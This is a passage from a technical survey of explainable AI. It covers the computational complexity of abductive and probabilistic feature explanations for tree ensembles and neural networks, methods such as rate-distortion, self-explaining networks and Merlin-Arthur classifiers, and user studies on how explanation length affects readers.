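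*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) reports that the methods able to handle the most trees convert the forest into a formula for a SAT or MaxSAT solver. A MaxSAT solver satisfies as many optional conditions as possible, so it can also minimise the number of fixed features. The paper instead develops a way to compile the forest into a logical circuit, which it uses to find explanations and the smallest changes that would alter a decision.

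Compilation could also make it possible to compute precision exactly again. Izza and colleagues show that a program can count completions efficiently for several kinds of decision diagrams and circuits, and can then run deletion with a precision test as it does for a tree. Compilation then becomes the hard step, since the resulting diagram may be far too large to build. In that case, the program must estimate precision by approximate counting or sampling.

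## What can be computed for neural networks

Choosing the features is hard for a single decision tree, but computing the precision of a chosen set is easy. Both are hard for a neural network, because networks can simulate logical circuits. If x and y are 0 or 1, a unit that outputs max(x + y − 1, 0) computes "x and y". "Not x" is 1 − x, and "x or y" is 1 − max(1 − x − y, 0). Every circuit of AND, OR and NOT operations therefore has an equivalent network of similar size, so explanation problems that are hard for circuits are also hard for networks.

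### Where the two difficulties come from

Wäldchen and colleagues proved their NP^PP theorem by starting from E-MAJ-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the first k variables of a logical formula can be set so that more than half of all settings of the other variables make the formula true. Choosing values for the first k variables is the NP part, and checking for a majority is the PP part.

The search for a small explanation differs from this in three ways. A program can only fix a feature at the instance's value or leave it free, so it can't choose values. The threshold is δ instead of one half. And the program may fix any k features, not just the first k. The proof removes these differences one at a time:

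1. **Values.** Each of the first k variables gets two copies, and the instance has 0 for one copy and 1 for the other. Fixing the first copy amounts to setting the variable to 0, and fixing the second amounts to setting it to 1. Whenever two copies disagree, a random extra feature decides the output. Those cases come out at exactly one half, so the total exceeds one half only if the formula has a majority in the cases where all copies agree.
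2. **Threshold.** More random features make the output true with some probability q, whatever the formula's value. If the formula is true with probability p, the output is true with probability p + (1 − p)q. To turn "more than 0.5" into "at least 0.9", for example, q has to be just under 0.8.
3. **Choice of features.** Each feature that the program should choose from gets a partner. The output can be true only if at least one feature in every pair has its value from the instance, and the program may fix as many features as there are pairs. A pair with neither feature fixed meets the condition with probability 3/4. Three such pairs would lower the precision to at most 27/64, which is below one half, so the program can spend at most two of its choices elsewhere. The proof makes those two useless by replacing each remaining variable with a combination of three features that stays random until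 all three are fixed.

A fast program for finding small explanations could therefore solve E-MAJ-SAT, and with it every other problem in NP^PP.

### What sampling removes, and what remains

The counting becomes much easier if the program may give either answer for sets whose probability of keeping the class is between δ − γ and δ. The program can then check a set by drawing 2 ln 3 / γ² random completions and accepting the set if the share that keeps the class is at least δ − γ/2. With γ = 0.05, that takes 879 completions. Each check is right with a probability of at least 2/3, and the user can make errors as rare as needed by repeating the check and taking the majority answer. The problem's complexity drops from NP^PP to NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of questions that a randomised program can answer efficiently with a small chance of error.

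Choosing the set remains hard even if the user would accept one much larger than the smallest. The proof uses SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of a formula's variables makes it true. Suppose the formula has 100 variables, δ is 0.95 and the gap is 0.05. The classifier has 11 features for each variable, and a variable counts as true only if all 11 are 1. The classifier outputs 1 if the formula is true, or if another 1,000,001 features are all 1. Every feature of the instance is 1.

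If some setting of the variables makes the formula true, there is a fairly small explanation, which fixes the features of every variable that is true in that setting, at most 1,100 features. Each other variable is false unless its 11 features all happen to be 1, which has a chance of 1 in 2,048. All the variables therefore take their values in that setting at least 95 per cent of the time.

If no setting works, the output can be 1 only when all 1,000,001 other features are 1. Any set of a million features leaves at least one of these free, so its precision is at most 1/2. The smallest explanation therefore has either at most 1,100 features or more than a million, and a program that could distinguish these two cases would solve SAT.

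The group of other features can be made larger still. Unless P = NP, no efficient program can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above 0, where d is the number of features. The set of all d features is already within a factor of d, so the theorem rules out any guarantee much better than that trivial one. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result, and that practical methods need either heuristics or a narrower class of networks.

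### Certainty compared with probability

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* proved that finding a smallest abductive explanation is Σ2p-hard for networks with yes/no inputs. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extended this result to numerical inputs and also considered *baseline* explanations, which replace each free feature with one standard value, such as a black pixel. In the table, n is the number of features and ε is any number above 0.

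| Values of the free features | Checking one set | Finding a smallest set | Approximation that is still hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| one standard value each | one run of the network | NP-complete | within n^(1−ε) |
| every allowed value | a coNP problem | Σ2p-complete | within n^(1/2−ε) |
| random values | a PP problem | NP^PP-hard | within n^(1−ε) |

The extension to numerical inputs must handle values such as 0.5, which yes/no inputs never take. Bassan and colleagues add units that compute | |x − ½| − ½ |, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1, and arrange the output so that the network predicts the instance's class whenever any of these units is positive. Only inputs made entirely of zeros and ones can then get a different class, so the numerical problem is at least as hard as the yes/no one.

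Allowing exceptions makes a smallest explanation harder to find in theory, but probabilities are usually easier to work with in practice. Sampling can estimate them for networks of any size, while verifiers scale poorly to large networks.

### An early heuristic: rate-distortion

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, borrowed their approach from data compression. The rate is the number of fixed features. The distortion is the average damage that random values for the free features do to the network's score Φ:

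D(S) = E[ ½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))² ],

where y is a random completion of S. If the score is always 0 or 1, the distortion is half the share of exceptions, so a precision of 0.95 corresponds to a distortion of 0.025.

They give each pixel a number s between 0 and 1 instead of trying sets of pixels. At 1 the pixel keeps its value, at 0 it becomes random, and in between it is a mixture of the two. The program gradually adjusts these numbers to minimise the distortion plus λ times their sum, so a larger λ favours shorter explanations. It avoids drawing samples at every step by treating the values entering each layer as normally distributed and tracking only their means and variances through the network.

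To test their ranking of pixels by relevance, Macdonald and colleagues started with random images and restored the original pixels, most relevant first. They compared their ranking with those of seven other methods, including LIME, on 50 images per dataset. For handwritten digits, distortion fell fastest with their ranking. For colour photographs from the STL-10 dataset, classified by the large network VGG-16, their ranking also led at first, but other methods did better once many pixels had been restored. The test measures the same quantity that their method minimises, which gives their method an advantage.

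The method ranks pixels without bounding the error that the normal approximation introduces. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extended it to any pre-trained model whose output changes smoothly enough for gradual adjustment, and tested it on images, audio and simulations of urban environments.

### Counting and sampling with error bounds

Izza and colleagues look for a locally minimal explanation instead of the smallest one. Their program starts from an abductive explanation and frees one feature at a time, as long as the estimated precision stays at or above the threshold δ. With high probability, the final precision is at least δ minus a small tolerance. But a single pass doesn't guarantee local minimality, as the loan tree showed.

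One version of the program estimates precision by approximate counting. It works on binarized networks, in which every weight and every hidden unit's output is 1 or −1. Each hidden unit's output then depends only on whether a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, so the whole network translates into a logical formula. A counter can estimate how many solutions that formula has.

Izza and colleagues tested this with a threshold of 0.99 on networks that each distinguish two handwritten digits in black-and-white images. The table shows four of the seven digit pairs.

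| Digits | Abductive explanation | With exceptions | Reduction | Average time with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | 28.8 pixels | 10.1 pixels | 65% | 345 s |
| 1 and 6 | 25.6 pixels | 9.0 pixels | 65% | 126 s |
| 3 and 8 | 29.7 pixels | 11.8 pixels | 60% | 118 s |
| 2 and 6 | 18.6 pixels | 12.0 pixels | 35% | 28 s |

They report that allowing exceptions shortened the explanations by one third to two thirds, and their figures support this. Six of the seven reductions were between 57 and 65 per cent. However, the abductive explanations took only about half a second each, and 11 of the 100 searches for the digits 0 and 8 timed out. Some of the reduction might also have been possible without exceptions, because the starting explanations were not necessarily the smallest.

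The other version estimates precision by sampling and works for any classifier. On random forests for 17 datasets, with a threshold of 0.95, it shortened the average explanation from 21.5 features to 2.9 on ionosphere and from 12.3 to 3.2 on German credit data. On parity5+5, where the class depends on whether a count is odd or even, the average fell only from 6.8 to 6.4. Average times ranged from 0.1 to 7 seconds.

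Izza and colleagues call the counting guarantee stronger because it limits the error to a factor, while sampling limits it to a fixed amount. The two guarantees are almost the same when the precision is close to 1. If the true precision is 0.99, a count within 5 per cent could give anything from 0.943 to 1.04, and a sample within 0.05 anything from 0.94 to 1. In their preliminary tests, the two methods gave similar results for thresholds up to 0.97. Counting the exceptions instead would limit the error much more tightly, since a 5 per cent error in their share of 0.01 changes the precision by only 0.0005.

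### Networks trained to explain themselves

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search altogether by training a network to output an explanation along with its prediction. The network gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features with a score of at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, each input goes through the network twice. The second time, only the selected features keep their values. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

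loss = prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss.

The prediction loss penalises wrong classes, as in ordinary training. The faithfulness loss penalises the network if its second prediction differs from its first. The size loss is the sum of the feature scores, and without it the network could select every feature. Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 and chose ξ by trying several values.

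The *robust* variant replaces the other features with the most damaging values an automated attack can find close to the originals. The *probabilistic* variant uses random values, and the *baseline* variant uses a standard value, such as a black pixel or a token that stands for a missing word.

For the robust variant, they tested a small network on handwritten digits (MNIST), the 18-layer ResNet18 on small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) and the 50-layer ResNet50 on photographs from ImageNet. They compared it with Anchors and with SIS, another method that searches for sufficient sets of pixels after training. Each cell shows the average share of the input that the explanation includes, followed by faithfulness, the share of test images whose explanation survived the attack.

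| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0%, 97.5% | 20.9%, 86.5% | 20.3%, 88.9% |
| SIS | 2.4%, 98.1% | 0.9%, 84.6% | 0.2%, 77.3% |
| Self-explaining network | 1.4%, 99.3% | 13.0%, 90.4% | 0.5%, 80.9% |
| Its change in accuracy (points) | +0.15 | −1.96 | −4.7 |

The self-explaining networks produced each explanation in well under a millisecond, while the other methods took minutes on ImageNet. However, training the self-explaining networks on ImageNet took about 80 hours instead of 21.

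One weakness of the comparison is that the self-explaining networks were trained to resist the kind of attack used in the test, while Anchors and SIS were applied to ordinary networks. A network trained this way may keep its prediction whichever pixels stay fixed. Showing that the selected pixels matter would require comparing the results with those from fixing random sets of the same size, or fixing none.

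Bassan and colleagues found that when ξ is close to zero, explanations contain about half the input, because the initial scores lie around the cut-off of 0.5 and training hardly changes them. In experiments with the language model BERT, the probabilistic explanations contained 50 per cent of the words in film reviews and 54 per cent in a sentence-comparison task. About 95 per cent of the explanations passed the test in both tasks, but training may have done little to select the words.

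Training for one kind of sufficiency doesn't guarantee another. When Bassan and colleagues blacked out the other pixels of the digits, only 12 per cent of the robust explanations kept the class. On CIFAR-10, 88 per cent of the probabilistic explanations passed when the free pixels varied slightly. When training and testing used the full range of pixel values, the explanations grew to 51 per cent of the image and only 16 per cent passed. High faithfulness near the instance is therefore poor evidence of high precision over all completions.

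### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

A network that selects its own explanation could use the selection to encode the class. Suppose pictures of boats and pictures of islands all contain both sea and sky. The part of the network that selects features could show the classifying part only sea for every boat and only sky for every island. The classifying part would learn this code and always be right, although neither sea nor sky distinguishes boats from islands.

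*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) prevents this with an adversary. Arthur is a classifier that sees only a few features of each input. A program called Merlin picks features that lead Arthur to the right class, and another called Morgana picks features that lead it to the wrong one. Arthur's input doesn't show which program picked the features, but Arthur may answer "don't know". If sea meant "boat", Morgana could select the sea around an island and Arthur would classify the image as a boat. Such a code therefore fails, and Merlin has to select features that really distinguish the classes.

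The guarantee depends on two error rates that anyone can measure on test data. Let ε_c be the rate at which Arthur fails with Merlin's features, and ε_s the rate at which Morgana's features produce the wrong class, each taken for the worse of the two classes. If the classes are equally common, the average precision of Merlin's features is at least

1 − ε_c − rε_s / (1 − ε_c + rε_s).

Here, precision instead means the probability that a real input with the same features has the same *true* class, so the guarantee is about the data as well as the classifier. This definition also needs no model of how features occur together.

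The difficulty is r, which depends both on how well Morgana finds misleading features compared with how well Merlin finds helpful ones, and on how unevenly features cluster in the data. With both error rates at 5 per cent, the guaranteed precision is 0.90 if r is 1, but only 0.71 if r is 6.

An invented dataset shows why clustering matters. One class has six pictures of a different fish each and one picture of six different fruits. The other class has six pictures of a single fruit each and one picture of all six fish. If Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, Arthur is wrong on only two of the 14 pictures. But each individual fish appears once in each class, so its precision is 1/2.

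Wäldchen and colleagues can't confirm that r is small for a given dataset. They tested the assumption on pairs of handwritten digits, where they could find other images that shared the selected pixels. The bound computed with a small r was always below the measured precision, which supports the assumption for these digits. The bound was close to the measured precision when many pixels were selected, but far too low when very few were.

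In their most useful experiment, they trained a classifier on census data to accept only men, and penalised Merlin for revealing the person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin signalled sex by showing education for men and working hours for women. When they also trained the classifier to resist Morgana, Merlin revealed sex despite the penalty. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide it again, but accuracy fell to 45 per cent and the classifier stopped discriminating.

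This worked after the team removed marital status and family relationship from the data. When these features were present, Merlin could use them to signal sex. An auditor would still need to recognise such substitutes and have a Morgana at least as capable as the owner's Merlin.

### What happens when features come back

Many explanation methods for images highlight some parts and hide the rest. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, show that the result can be fragile. For one photograph, the parts that LIME selected were enough for a large image model to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but adding three more parts of the photograph changed its answer to "coral reef".

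An explanation is *hard stable* up to radius r if adding any r or fewer of the hidden features leaves the prediction unchanged. Its *stability rate* is the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. A low rate indicates a problem that probabilistic explanations also have, which is that a further fact about the instance can undermine the stated reason. But a high rate does not imply high precision, because here the features that stay hidden are set to a standard value and the added ones have their true values. Stability also compares predictions only with the prediction for the highlighted parts, so a user has to check separately that this prediction matches the one for the whole image.

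Jin and colleagues estimate the stability rate by sampling, with the same Hoeffding bound as for precision. They also offer a test that needs less computation. If 459 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, then with 99 per cent confidence at most 1 per cent of additions would change it. This result is useful, but it doesn't certify hard stability, as they say it does, because hard stability allows no exceptions.

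*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) proves hard stability, but for an altered model. The altered model averages the original model's output over many copies of the input, each with random features hidden. Averaging makes the model react less to any single feature, which makes the proof possible, but too much averaging reduces accuracy. Jin and colleagues recommend a milder version. They prove that if each feature stays visible with probability λ, the gap between 1 and a certain lower bound on the stability rate is multiplied by λ. With λ at 0.5, a bound of 0.80 rises to 0.90.

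### Proven, estimated and trained for

The size of the networks grows as the guarantee weakens. The table lists the largest networks and inputs in the experiments on each method.

| Method | Status of the claim | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier-based explanations, such as FAME | proved for every completion in a small region | a fairly deep network on colour photographs |
| Approximate counting | precision estimated, with an error bound | binarized networks on pairs of digits |
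| Sampling by Izza and colleagues | precision estimated, with an error bound | random forests with up to 36 features |
| Stability rate | stability estimated, with an error bound | a large image model (Vision Transformer) |
| Merlin-Arthur classifiers | average precision bounded, if r is small | pairs of digits |
| Rate-distortion | approximated, with no error bound | VGG-16 on colour photographs |
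| Self-explaining networks | trained for, then tested on other inputs | ResNet50 on ImageNet, and BERT |

The random forests listed for sampling in the table are only the largest models that Izza and colleagues tried. A user can also take the features that a self-explaining network selects for a decision and estimate their precision for that decision. If the estimate is too low, the user can add features and test the new set on fresh samples.

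## Whether shorter explanations help the people who read them

The usual argument for accepting explanations that have exceptions is that people can't cope with long ones. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche and colleagues write that people can keep about seven pieces of information in short-term memory and process only four or five interacting variables. Izza and colleagues consider an explanation with 12 features too long for human decision-makers because it exceeds "seven plus or minus two". These numbers come from psychology experiments that did not involve explanations of decisions.

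### What the psychologists measured

The number seven comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956). One limit in that paper is the span of immediate memory, such as how many digits people can repeat straight after hearing them. Another is the span of absolute judgment, such as how many musical tones they can tell apart when they hear one at a time. Both are close to seven, but Miller suspected this was a coincidence.

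Neither task is much like reading an explanation, because a refused loan applicant has the list of conditions on paper and can reread it. Memory matters more if the applicant later wants to describe the reasons to an adviser. Even then, Miller points out that people can remember more by grouping items into larger chunks, so seven chunks may hold more than seven features.

The limit of about four comes instead from *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998), which argues that thinking is limited by how many variables a person has to relate at once. In one of its examples, someone's choice of restaurant depends on how much money they have, how important the occasion is and how hungry they are, and each factor changes the effect of the others. The choice itself is the fourth variable, and four is about as many as adults can relate in a single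 step.

*How many variables can humans process?* (2005) tested this limit with graphs of statistical interactions, which are hard to split into simpler parts. People were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones. With five-way interactions, they did no better than chance.

But Halford and colleagues also say that people get around the limit by dividing a task into steps. A task with many steps can still be easy, like counting peas in a box or checking a list of conditions. The applicant checks the income condition, then the guarantor condition, and only has to remember whether all the conditions so far were true. A list of 12 takes longer than a list of three, but no single step is harder.

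The limit does matter to a reader who wants to know how the conditions work together, for example whether the guarantor would still be necessary if the applicant had no debts. Relaxing the explanation's guarantee may not make this easier, because it can drop one of the interacting features from the explanation even though the model still uses it.

### Experiments on length

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) report experiments on how the length of an explanation affects readers. Participants read rules about the food or medicine that suited an imaginary alien, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew. In the 2018 experiments, they judged whether a recommendation was consistent with the rules. In the 2019 experiments,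 they also made recommendations and judged whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference.

| | 2018 experiments | 2019 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed in the tests of length | 161 | 128 |
| Lines in the rule set | 2, 6 or 10 | 2, 5 or 10 |
| Extra time per line | 3.3 to 3.8 s | 1.0 to 1.2 s |
| Extra time per intermediate concept | 4.6 to 8.4 s | 5.9 to 6.0 s |

Longer rule sets slowed readers down, although in 2019 the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two stories. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of length and suggest that their instructions, which put accuracy before speed, made people slow down instead of making mistakes. Narayanan and colleagues describe the effect as small, but accuracy fell with length, and the drop was statistically significant in the medical story. If their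 published coefficients are changes in the share of correct answers, as seems likely from the reported significance levels, going from two lines to ten lowered accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points.

The type of question mattered more than the length of the explanation. In the 2019 tests of length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed fact than to make a recommendation, as much time as 14 to 18 extra lines would have added. They also made more mistakes. A refused applicant is likely to ask about the effect of a changed fact, and a shorter list of conditions doesn't answer that question.

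Grouping conditions under a new name didn't help either. In both sets of experiments, people took 8 to 15 seconds longer when the rules defined a named concept and then referred to it than when the rules spelled out the conditions each time. Miller's chunks may save effort only once people know them well.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about abductive and probabilistic explanations. Readers were given whole rule sets and had to find the line that applied, whereas an explanation of one decision is a single rule that the reader already knows applies. None of the rules had a stated rate of exceptions. Both teams also excluded people who failed the practice questions, and length may matter most to those people. The 2019 analysis left out 533 of the 900 people recruited, most of them for this reason.

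If an extra condition takes as long to read as an extra line did, cutting an explanation from 11 conditions to 5 saves between 6 and 23 seconds. Someone who has just been refused a mortgage would hardly notice the difference, but a clinician who reads 100 explanations a day could save more than half an hour.

Earlier research doesn't consistently favour short explanations. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, in which complete explanations helped people understand how a recommendation system worked. They also cite work by Bussone and colleagues (2015), in which very detailed explanations increased clinicians' trust in a system that advised them but made them rely on it too much. Short or absent explanations avoided this over-reliance but reduced trust.

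### The user study of Anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors, their sampling-based rules, on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students first saw ten of a model's predictions without explanations, then one explanation, and later a second. They predicted the model's output for ten new cases before the first explanation and after each one, and could answer "I don't know". Each student used anchors for one dataset and LIME's weighted sums for the other. The table shows how often they gave an answer and how often those answers were right, for a dataset on income (adult) and one on reoffending.

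| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: right | Reoffending: answered | Reoffending: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 55% | 64% | 83% |
| one from LIME | 89% | 68% | 55% | 98% |
| one anchor | 43% | 100% | 25% | 98% |
| two from LIME | 79% | 90% | 63% | 73% |
| two anchors | 62% | 87% | 45% | 96% |

Anchors helped the students mainly by letting them tell when a rule didn't apply. After one anchor on the income data, they answered fewer than half the questions but got all of those right, and they took 13 seconds per prediction instead of 28.5 with LIME. However, they correctly predicted only about 43 per cent of all cases, compared with 61 per cent after one LIME explanation. Anchors are therefore better when wrong predictions do serious harm, but LIME is better otherwise. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

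Ribeiro and colleagues also tested a system that answers questions about photographs. With one anchor, 93 and 99 per cent of the students' answers were right on the two photographs, compared with 58 and 76 per cent with LIME.

This is good evidence that people can use short rules with exceptions. It doesn't show that such rules are better than longer ones without exceptions, because the students never saw an abductive explanation. It also isn't evidence about the effect of length, since both kinds of explanation had at most five terms.

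No user study from 2024 to 2026 appears to compare abductive and probabilistic explanations of the same decisions. Koriche and colleagues (2026) still base their case for short explanations on work by Miller, Halford, Narayanan, Lage and their colleagues.

### How often relaxation reaches the target

Even if seven features were the right limit, allowing exceptions would not always shorten an explanation enough to meet it. In the naive Bayes experiments described earlier, Izza and Marques-Silva (2022) set targets of nine, seven and four features to suit the cognitive capacity of human decision-makers (*On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs*). No people read the resulting explanations, so success means only that an explanation met its target length.

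On the mushroom data, the average explanation length fell from 10.7 features to 5.1 with a threshold δ of 0.95 and a target of seven. The table shows, for five of the ten datasets, the share of explanations that met each target at the same threshold.

| Dataset | Average abductive length | Target of nine | Target of seven | Target of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mushroom | 10.7 | 96% | 90% | 54% |
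| agaricus | 10.3 | 95% | 92% | 55% |
| chess | 12.1 | 68% | 64% | 46% |
| kr-vs-kp | 12.2 | 64% | 64% | 43% |
| adult | 6.8 | 100% | 99% | 80% |

On adult and five other datasets, the abductive explanations already averaged fewer than seven features, so there was little need to shorten them by allowing exceptions. The other four appear to be two datasets, each listed under two names. Agaricus is a genus of mushrooms, kr-vs-kp is a chess endgame, and each pair has the same number of features and almost identical accuracies. The main evidence that allowing exceptions makes long explanations short enough to use therefore comes from one dataset where it usually works and another where it fails for about a third of decisions.

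Averages can hide those failures. The chess explanations averaged 5.5 features, below the target of seven, but those that missed the target had at least eight. The overall average was low because the others averaged about four at most.

Izza and colleagues also tested decision diagrams, the flowcharts whose branches can rejoin, on six datasets with six to nine features each. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanations.

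| Dataset | Features | δ = 1 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lending | 9 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| tic-tac-toe | 9 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| postoperative | 8 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| monk2 | 6 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| xd6 | 9 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| corral | 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

A threshold of 0.95 made almost no difference except on xd6. Explanations for the two datasets with the longest ones still averaged more than seven features even at 0.90.

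Arithmetic explains much of this. All completions count equally here, so a set of features with one exception needs at least 20 completions to reach a precision of 0.95. With yes/no features, this requires at least five free features, so such a set can fix at most one feature of a six-feature input. On corral, the explanations with two features had a precision of 93.8 per cent, which is what one exception among 16 completions would give. This meets a threshold of 0.90 but not 0.95.

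Decisions close to the boundary between classes can also need long explanations at any high threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which the model predicted an income class with a probability of only 0.57. The anchor for this prediction needs nine conditions, including country, race, marital status and occupation.

### What a reader may lose

One refused applicant who meets every condition disproves a guarantee that has no exceptions. Izza and colleagues make a related case for rigour, arguing that a human decision-maker can independently check an explanation that has a mathematical proof.

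If the lender instead claims a rate of 95 per cent, it can reply that the refused applicant is one of the exceptions. Refuting the claim takes a sample of matching applicants, which an applicant acting alone could hardly gather. Suppose the true rate is only 80 per cent, and a consumer group randomly samples 50 matching applicants. If the lender's claim were true, the chance of finding seven or more exceptions would be about 1 per cent. At the true rate, the chance is about 90 per cent, so the group would probably expose the false claim.

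Supporters of probabilistic explanations can reply that long guarantees are also hard to test from outside. If each of 12 yes/no conditions holds for half of all applicants, independently of the others, only one applicant in 4,096 meets all 12, compared with one in 32 for five conditions. Applicants may never find a counterexample to a long rule because it applies to almost nobody. This argument is good for applicants but weaker for a regulator with access to the model, who can check the proof.

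Readers may also misunderstand what "95 per cent" refers to. They could take it as the model's confidence, the chance that the decision is correct, or the share of real applicants who would get the same decision. The last reading is right only if the distribution describes real applicants. In the naive Bayes experiments, the 95 per cent is a share of all combinations of feature values. Anchors adds a second figure, because Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of 0.95 with 95 per cent confidence.

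Clearer wording would solve part of this problem. A lender that has counted its past decisions could write, "Of the last 100 applicants with your income and debt ratio, we approved 98." It could also give the short explanation first and offer the full guarantee to anyone who wants to challenge the decision. This would keep the benefits of both, but only where a program can find the guarantee. The applicant would still need to know that the short explanation has exceptions.

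### An experiment that would settle the matter

The most useful experiment would explain the same decisions by one model to two groups of people. One group would get the smallest abductive explanation of each decision, and the other would get the smallest probabilistic explanation at δ = 0.95. The model should be small enough for a program to find both explanations and count every exception to the probabilistic one. An invented subject, like the aliens' diets, would stop people from relying on what they already know.

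Two further groups would separate the effect of length from the effect of exceptions. One would see short explanations without exceptions, and the other would see long explanations with exceptions. The researchers would have to choose other decisions of similar difficulty for these groups, because one decision rarely has all four kinds of explanation.

Everyone would do five tasks:

1. Predict the model's decision for new cases drawn from the stated distribution, with "I don't know" as an option.
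2. Judge whether changing one feature would change a decision.
3. Use a list of past decisions to spot explanations that the researchers have made false.
4. Choose the correct meaning of "95 per cent" from several options.
5. Repeat the first task a day later without seeing the explanations again, when memory limits are most likely to matter.

The researchers should decide beforehand how heavily to penalise a wrong prediction. In the Anchors study, one anchor beat one LIME explanation on the income data only if the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about 0.63 of the reward for a right one. They should also keep participants who struggle with the practice questions, since lenders can't choose applicants who are good at logic. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 70 and 80 per cent correct, each group would need about 290 people answering one question each,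 or fewer people answering several.

Probabilistic explanations would be worth using if their readers predicted new cases better and were no worse at spotting false explanations. If short explanations without exceptions worked just as well, lenders would have no reason to accept exceptions where a short guaranteed explanation exists. If length affected only how long tasks took, the case for relaxing the guarantee would depend on the value of saving seconds.
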